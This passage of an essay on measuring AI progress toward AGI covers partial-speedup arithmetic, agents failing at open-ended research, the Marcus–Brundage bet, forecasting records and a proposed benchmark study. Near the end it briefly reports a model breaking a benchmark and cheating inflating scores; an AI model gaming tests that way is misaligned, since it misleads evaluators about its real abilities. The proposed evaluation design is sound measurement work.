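Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users. That is fair for the typical new app, but the number that find some audience may still have grown, from about 10,500 (21% of 50,000) to about 14,000 (14% of 100,000). These figures are rough because the share and the number of apps come from different months.

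### A tenfold gain on one step

The output of finished software can grow more slowly than the output of code because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a program takes ten hours to produce, with three spent writing the code and seven spent finding out what the client wants, reviewing the code and testing it. If AI makes writing the code ten times as fast, that step takes 18 minutes and the whole job takes 7.3 hours. The developer then finishes about 37% more programs in the same time.

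In general, if a step takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, the job takes this fraction of its former time:

1 − s + s/k

Even if the writing took no time, the job would still take seven hours. If s is the share of the job's time spent on writing, output could rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), or 1.43 in this case. Demirer and colleagues cite the economist Jones for the same limit, with s as the automated tasks' share of spending.

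This arithmetic fits their results if producing commits takes about 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would cut the total time to 77% of what it was (64% + 36%/2.8), which allows 30% more releases. Nobody measured the 36%, but it is plausible. So a large gain on one step is consistent with a small gain in finished work.

This calculation assumes that the other steps take the same time as before, but AI can make them longer. If reviewing the AI's code adds two hours, the job takes 9.3 hours and almost all the time saved is lost. If it adds three hours, the job takes longer than it did without AI, as the tasks did in METR's first trial.

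Output rises much faster once AI can speed up most of the job:

| Share of the job that becomes ten times as fast | Time for the whole job | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 46% | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 19% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10% | 10 times |

Going from 60% to 90% of the steps in a job adds more output than going from none to 60%. Output could therefore change little for years while models improve steadily, then rise quickly once they can do the last few steps. It could also stay nearly flat if models keep improving only at steps they already do well. Output depends more on how many steps improve than on the size of the largest improvement.

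### Two unpublished research questions

The steps that remain often involve deciding what to do and judging whether the result is good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these abilities with the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

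The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own and abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent failed a few times to find a useful signal inside the model and concluded that none existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly identified serious problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing the research.

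Neither slow adoption nor delays by human colleagues can explain this result. More money probably wouldn't have helped either, since both agents spent less than half of their model budget. The agents lacked the capability to succeed even under generous conditions, which is the best evidence here for the critics. But the result also narrows the critics' claim, because models have improved quickly at RLI projects, which are hard to grade but come with a clear brief. The agents failed on the research questions, where they had to decide for themselves what evidence would count as an answer.

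Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so the choice of model or harness probably doesn't fully explain them. They did not give human researchers the same six days, and the original authors had spent months on their papers.

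The study also can't measure progress, because it has no earlier model for comparison and predates Astra and Fable 5.2. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. Running an old and a new model on the same fresh questions, with graders who don't know which model gave each answer, would show whether research judgement is improving.

### When useful output stays flat

When an outcome stays flat, that is good evidence against a claim that it would change. If someone said in 2025 that AI would greatly increase the use of new apps within a year, the app store data count heavily against that claim. The data are much weaker evidence about whether models became better at making apps. People have only so much time to try new ones, so total use might hardly rise even if every new app were excellent.

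OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients may be commissioning more ambitious work, so they won't necessarily spend less on freelancers even if a model can complete many old projects.

People can also cite slow adoption to explain away any disappointing result, unless they say what should happen once developers adopt the tools. Among developers who already use them, the remaining explanations are that people still do the slow steps themselves or that AI does those steps badly. If developers hand over the whole job, including the decisions and the review, and still finish little more, it becomes much more likely that AI does the slow steps badly. This matters for OpenAI's Charter definition of AGI because deciding what to build and checking that it works are also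 economically valuable work.

Rising output may also reflect wider use rather than a more capable model. If a model makes each user 10% more productive and the share of workers using it grows from 20% to 40%, the average gain across all workers doubles from 2% to 4% with no change in the model.

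## Evidence over six months to two years that could settle the dispute

People on both sides can fit almost any result to their view once they have seen it. Enthusiasts can blame slow adoption if useful output stays flat, and critics can attribute a jump in scores to training for the test. This is much harder if they have made a prediction in advance, with a deadline and a rule for judging it.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

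The best-known prediction of this kind is a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agree that this would be strong evidence of generality. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

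At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000/22,000). The 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the bet, and may take months to do so. A task counts if it is technically feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no company has tried it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in hardware.

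The judges have no reason to rule before the deadline, so the right-hand column is only an informal estimate:

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably close |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Doubtful |
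| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Done for some simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Often possible, but not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Probably not close |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Probably not close |
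| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Close |

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did the six easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four.

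Of those four, the proof task is the most likely to succeed. Claude had already written millions of lines of checkable proof for the Riemann hypothesis. But the agreed test is strict, because a system must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95% chance on each paper would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need almost 97% on each to have a 50% chance of passing.

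If Brundage gets the proofs and all six easier tasks, he has seven. The eighth would have to be a great book, screenplay or discovery. The two writing tasks look unpromising, since Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged in *AI #190* in October that writing "still needs work".

Discovery is harder to judge. *AI #189*, from the same newsletter, reports that OpenAI's October release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of computing on each. The judges would have to decide whether solving problems posed by others shifts a paradigm, and whether mathematics counts as science. According to *AI #191*, 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, though they are not neutral.

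Success on the easier tasks isn't certain either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. For code, the difficulty is reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, models would complete half of the software tasks that take people years, provided the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. It expected 90% reliability only on tasks that take people hours or days.

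The bet holds both men to what they said in 2024, but it doesn't measure much. Marcus would win even if AI could do seven of the ten tasks, including most of the expert work on the list. Forrester's complaint that several tasks require superintelligence is fair for the last few. The bet also gives only one result, on one date, and doesn't record how earlier models did.

### How the forecasting panels did

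The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which collects dated forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some of these forecasts with results up to October 2026. He joined the panel in August 2025, and the last two rows give his own forecasts, which were higher than most:

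| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

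The five forecasts in the table were all too low, but the errors are not independent, and a single wrong assumption could explain most of them. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The table also covers only questions he chose to discuss.

Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue but were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Both sides can explain that combination, so the panel's record doesn't favour either.

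The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as those on the Clay Institute's list was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such a solution in July 2025, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The Riemann proof of November 2026 counts against Marcus, although AI did not produce it alone, since Alpöge took part. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon. By Todd's reckoning, what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

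Individual forecasters had similar trouble. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a forecaster who had since joined METR, reports that her software predictions from 14 January already seemed much too conservative a month later. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades a set of predictions for the year. One came true in July, when several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another required a model to turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text game with ten hours of excellent play, and none had done so.

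Forecasts of AGI are much harder to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts LEAP with the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost, and its median forecast is 2050. Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition. He graded two of last year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, but nobody can grade this one until he says what would count as AGI.

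### Predictions that could fail

A fair test of generality needs new *task families*, sets of tasks that share a format and rules, as the Witness games do. Suppose people solve 70% of the tasks in a well-known public family and the same share in one that testers have just invented. A model with general abilities should do about as well on both. If developers have mainly trained it for well-known tests, it should do much worse on the new family, and later models should catch up only after the testers publish it.

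ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the question, because both sides would expect scores on a famous test to rise quickly. To settle it, someone would have needed to keep a similar set of tasks secret from the start and run the same models on it.

Each side should also commit to numerical predictions. An enthusiast might predict that publishing a family adds at most 10 points to later models' scores, and a critic that it adds at least 25. An increase of 17 points would contradict both predictions.

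Brockman's claim about an AGI's weakest abilities also implies that Astra or its successors should do at least as well as the typical adult on every family of tasks that nearly all adults can do. Walsh in effect predicted that testers would find exceptions when he offered to eat his hat.

### A study that could separate the two sides

A study to test these predictions would have six steps:

1. The organisers list kinds of mental work, using both occupations and the abilities that psychologists distinguish, and draw from the list at random. Several independent teams then write 40 new task families with ten tasks each. The organisers add 20 families from well-known public tests.
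2. A broad sample of adults does the tasks first, with the same instructions, tools and time limits that the models will have. Specialists do the tasks that need training.
3. An independent organisation keeps the tasks and runs all the tests. Each side gives it written predictions before the first round.
4. At month 0, it tests the best available models in two harnesses, a plain one that is the same for everyone and the one each developer recommends. Every model gets the same budget.
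5. The organisation then draws lots to publish 20 of the 40 new families, with sample answers. The other 20 stay secret and supply the anchor items, the unchanged tasks that link one round to the next.
6. At months 6, 12 and 24, it runs the month-0 models beside the newest ones. They all take fresh tasks from the published families, the secret anchor items, and 20 families written for that round.

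The most important part of the procedure is drawing lots in the fifth step to decide which families to publish. The published and secret families should then be alike, on average, in every other way, so if later models gain more on the published ones, publication is the likely cause.

More families let the study detect smaller effects. Suppose a new model's gain over an old one varies between families with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average gain over 20 secret families then has a standard error of 20/√20, or 4.5 points, so it has to exceed about 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. The difference in average gain between 20 published and 20 secret families has a standard error of 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 6.3 points, so it has to exceed about 12. The gains from Sol to Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness differed by about 50 points, and the study would easily detect a difference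 that large if it held across all the families.

Using many task families also helps keep the quirks of any one format from distorting the results. Burnell and colleagues warn that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores for both people and models, so they recommend mixing multiple choice with open answers and text with images.

The study would report scores from both harnesses to address a disagreement that no single setup can resolve. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, but they admit that the harness then changes how intelligent a model seems, as if people became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

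As prices fall, a fixed budget buys more in each round of testing. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 47% a quarter over the past three years, according to Stewart's October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, $50 in the last round would buy what cost about $8,000 in the first. Customers benefit from lower prices, but to find out whether the models themselves improved, the testers also need to limit the number of attempts and the reasoning allowed on each.

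The organisers also need a rule about cheating before they start. Epoch AI's October newsletter mentions that Astra found a creative way to break Epoch's board-game benchmark, and METR's results for Sol show how much cheating can change a score.

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| At month 0, models do as well on new families as on familiar ones of equal difficulty for people | Abilities are general | Scores mostly reflect practice |
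| Later models gain equally on published and secret families | Progress is general | Developers gain mainly by targeting tests |
| Later models gain only on published families | Developers gain mainly by targeting tests | Rising benchmark scores show general progress |
| Models gain widely, but only where a program can check the answer | Progress depends on automatic checking | AI can soon do most mental work |
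| Models gain only in the developers' own harnesses | The software around models is improving | The models themselves are improving |
| After two years, models still fail some families that nearly all adults can do | The critics' claim about breadth | AGI has arrived, by any definition that counts the weakest ability |
| The new models do no better than the old ones in any group | Progress has stalled | Recent trends will continue |

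Several of these results could occur together. For example, models might gain 30 points on the published families and 15 on the secret ones. Progress would then be real, but scores on the published families would overstate it by a factor of two.

### What six months and two years can decide

The first round alone could detect a large failure on fresh tasks, because it compares new task families with familiar ones before anyone has practised on the new ones. If the best models do equally well on both, the critics' central prediction fails.

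Six months is also enough to detect a large jump. If a new model beats the old one by 25 points on secret families, luck is very unlikely to explain the gain. A gain of 5 points would be too small to interpret.

The effect of publication takes longer to measure. A model released at month 6 may have finished most of its training before the testers published anything, so equal gains on published and secret families at that point would be weak evidence against targeting. By month 12, the developers of most new models will have had access to the published families during training.

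Rates measured over a few months are too uncertain to show a lasting change of pace, so detecting one requires the full two years. Judging breadth also requires two years, because models that fail a family of tasks at months 0 and 6 may learn it with the next release. If successive generations improve on other tasks but still fail that family at month 24, the failure probably reflects a real gap in capability.

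### Practical obstacles

Companies withdraw old models, which would ruin the comparison with month 0. The organisers could ask developers to keep the first round's models available for two years, but they should also include several open-weight models, which they could store and rerun themselves. They could then compare rounds even if no company kept its models available.

The tasks are hard to keep secret because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the tasks. Developers could promise to delete them, and the task families written for each round would help check whether they had kept that promise. If new models beat old ones by 30 points on the anchor items but by only 10 on the new families, the anchor items have probably leaked.

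Testing is also expensive. Dreamina's *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* cites ARC Prize's figure of $26,098 for one run of Astra through ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. At that price, running 600 tasks on eight models in two harnesses would cost about $4.6 million per round. A limit of $50 per task would cap this at $480,000 but would exclude much of the longest work. Paying specialists to set a human baseline on long tasks would add a lot to the cost.

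The public may not have access to the most capable models. According to AGI Society, OpenAI says an internal model stronger than Astra produced its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another on the Clay Institute's list. A study of released models would therefore lag behind what companies can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could run the same tasks on internal models.

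That access depends on politics as well as on the companies. At the start of October, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that the White House was cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Two weeks later, he reported that the institute had regained access.

Developers can also refuse to take part. The testers could still buy access to the public models and run them in the common harness, though perhaps not in the setup the developer would have chosen. The organisers should announce before the first round which developers have agreed to take part, and publish every result, to stop developers from withdrawing after a bad score.

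#### Projects that already do part of this

ARC Prize has private games, human baselines and two harnesses. METR runs models from different years on the same long tasks, and the Center for AI Safety uses human graders for work that no program can check. Epoch AI tests many models itself and has started to audit other people's benchmarks. One of its newest benchmarks, InnovationEval, tests whether models can automate AI research, and the short answer in October was that they could not yet. Google DeepMind is building secret tests with academic researchers.

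Sarma and colleagues also list Apollo Research, RAND and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that do some of this work. They recommend long-term funding for it from outside the companies that make the models. Most of what is needed therefore exists, and the largest gap is a broad set of families in which the material to be made public is chosen at random. Witness shows how informative even one comparison family can be, but its designers built it after ARC-AGI-3 was famous.

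### Disagreements about AGI that would remain

Even if the study succeeds and everyone accepts its results, people could still disagree about whether the models are AGI, because they disagree about whom a model has to match. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system with every human cognitive ability, including the kind of originality that produced general relativity. He would also require physical skill. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, says he shares this definition. By that standard, a system that could do all ten tasks in Marcus's bet would still not be AGI if it could not play tennis. A definition based on a well-educated adult would be far easier to meet.

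Cost limits differ too. A system that used $1 million of computing to write one excellent legal brief would satisfy the terms of the bet but exceed LEAP's limit of five times the human cost. People will also keep disagreeing about whether to judge a model by its average or its weakest ability, and whether its tools count as part of the model.

Some people use "AGI" to mean a change in the economy rather than a capability. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, a model could pass every test in the study and still not be AGI in the economic sense.

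Some computer scientists avoid the term because they think it can never be defined or measured, according to Fortune (2026). They could still use the study's results, since its predictions can all be stated without it.
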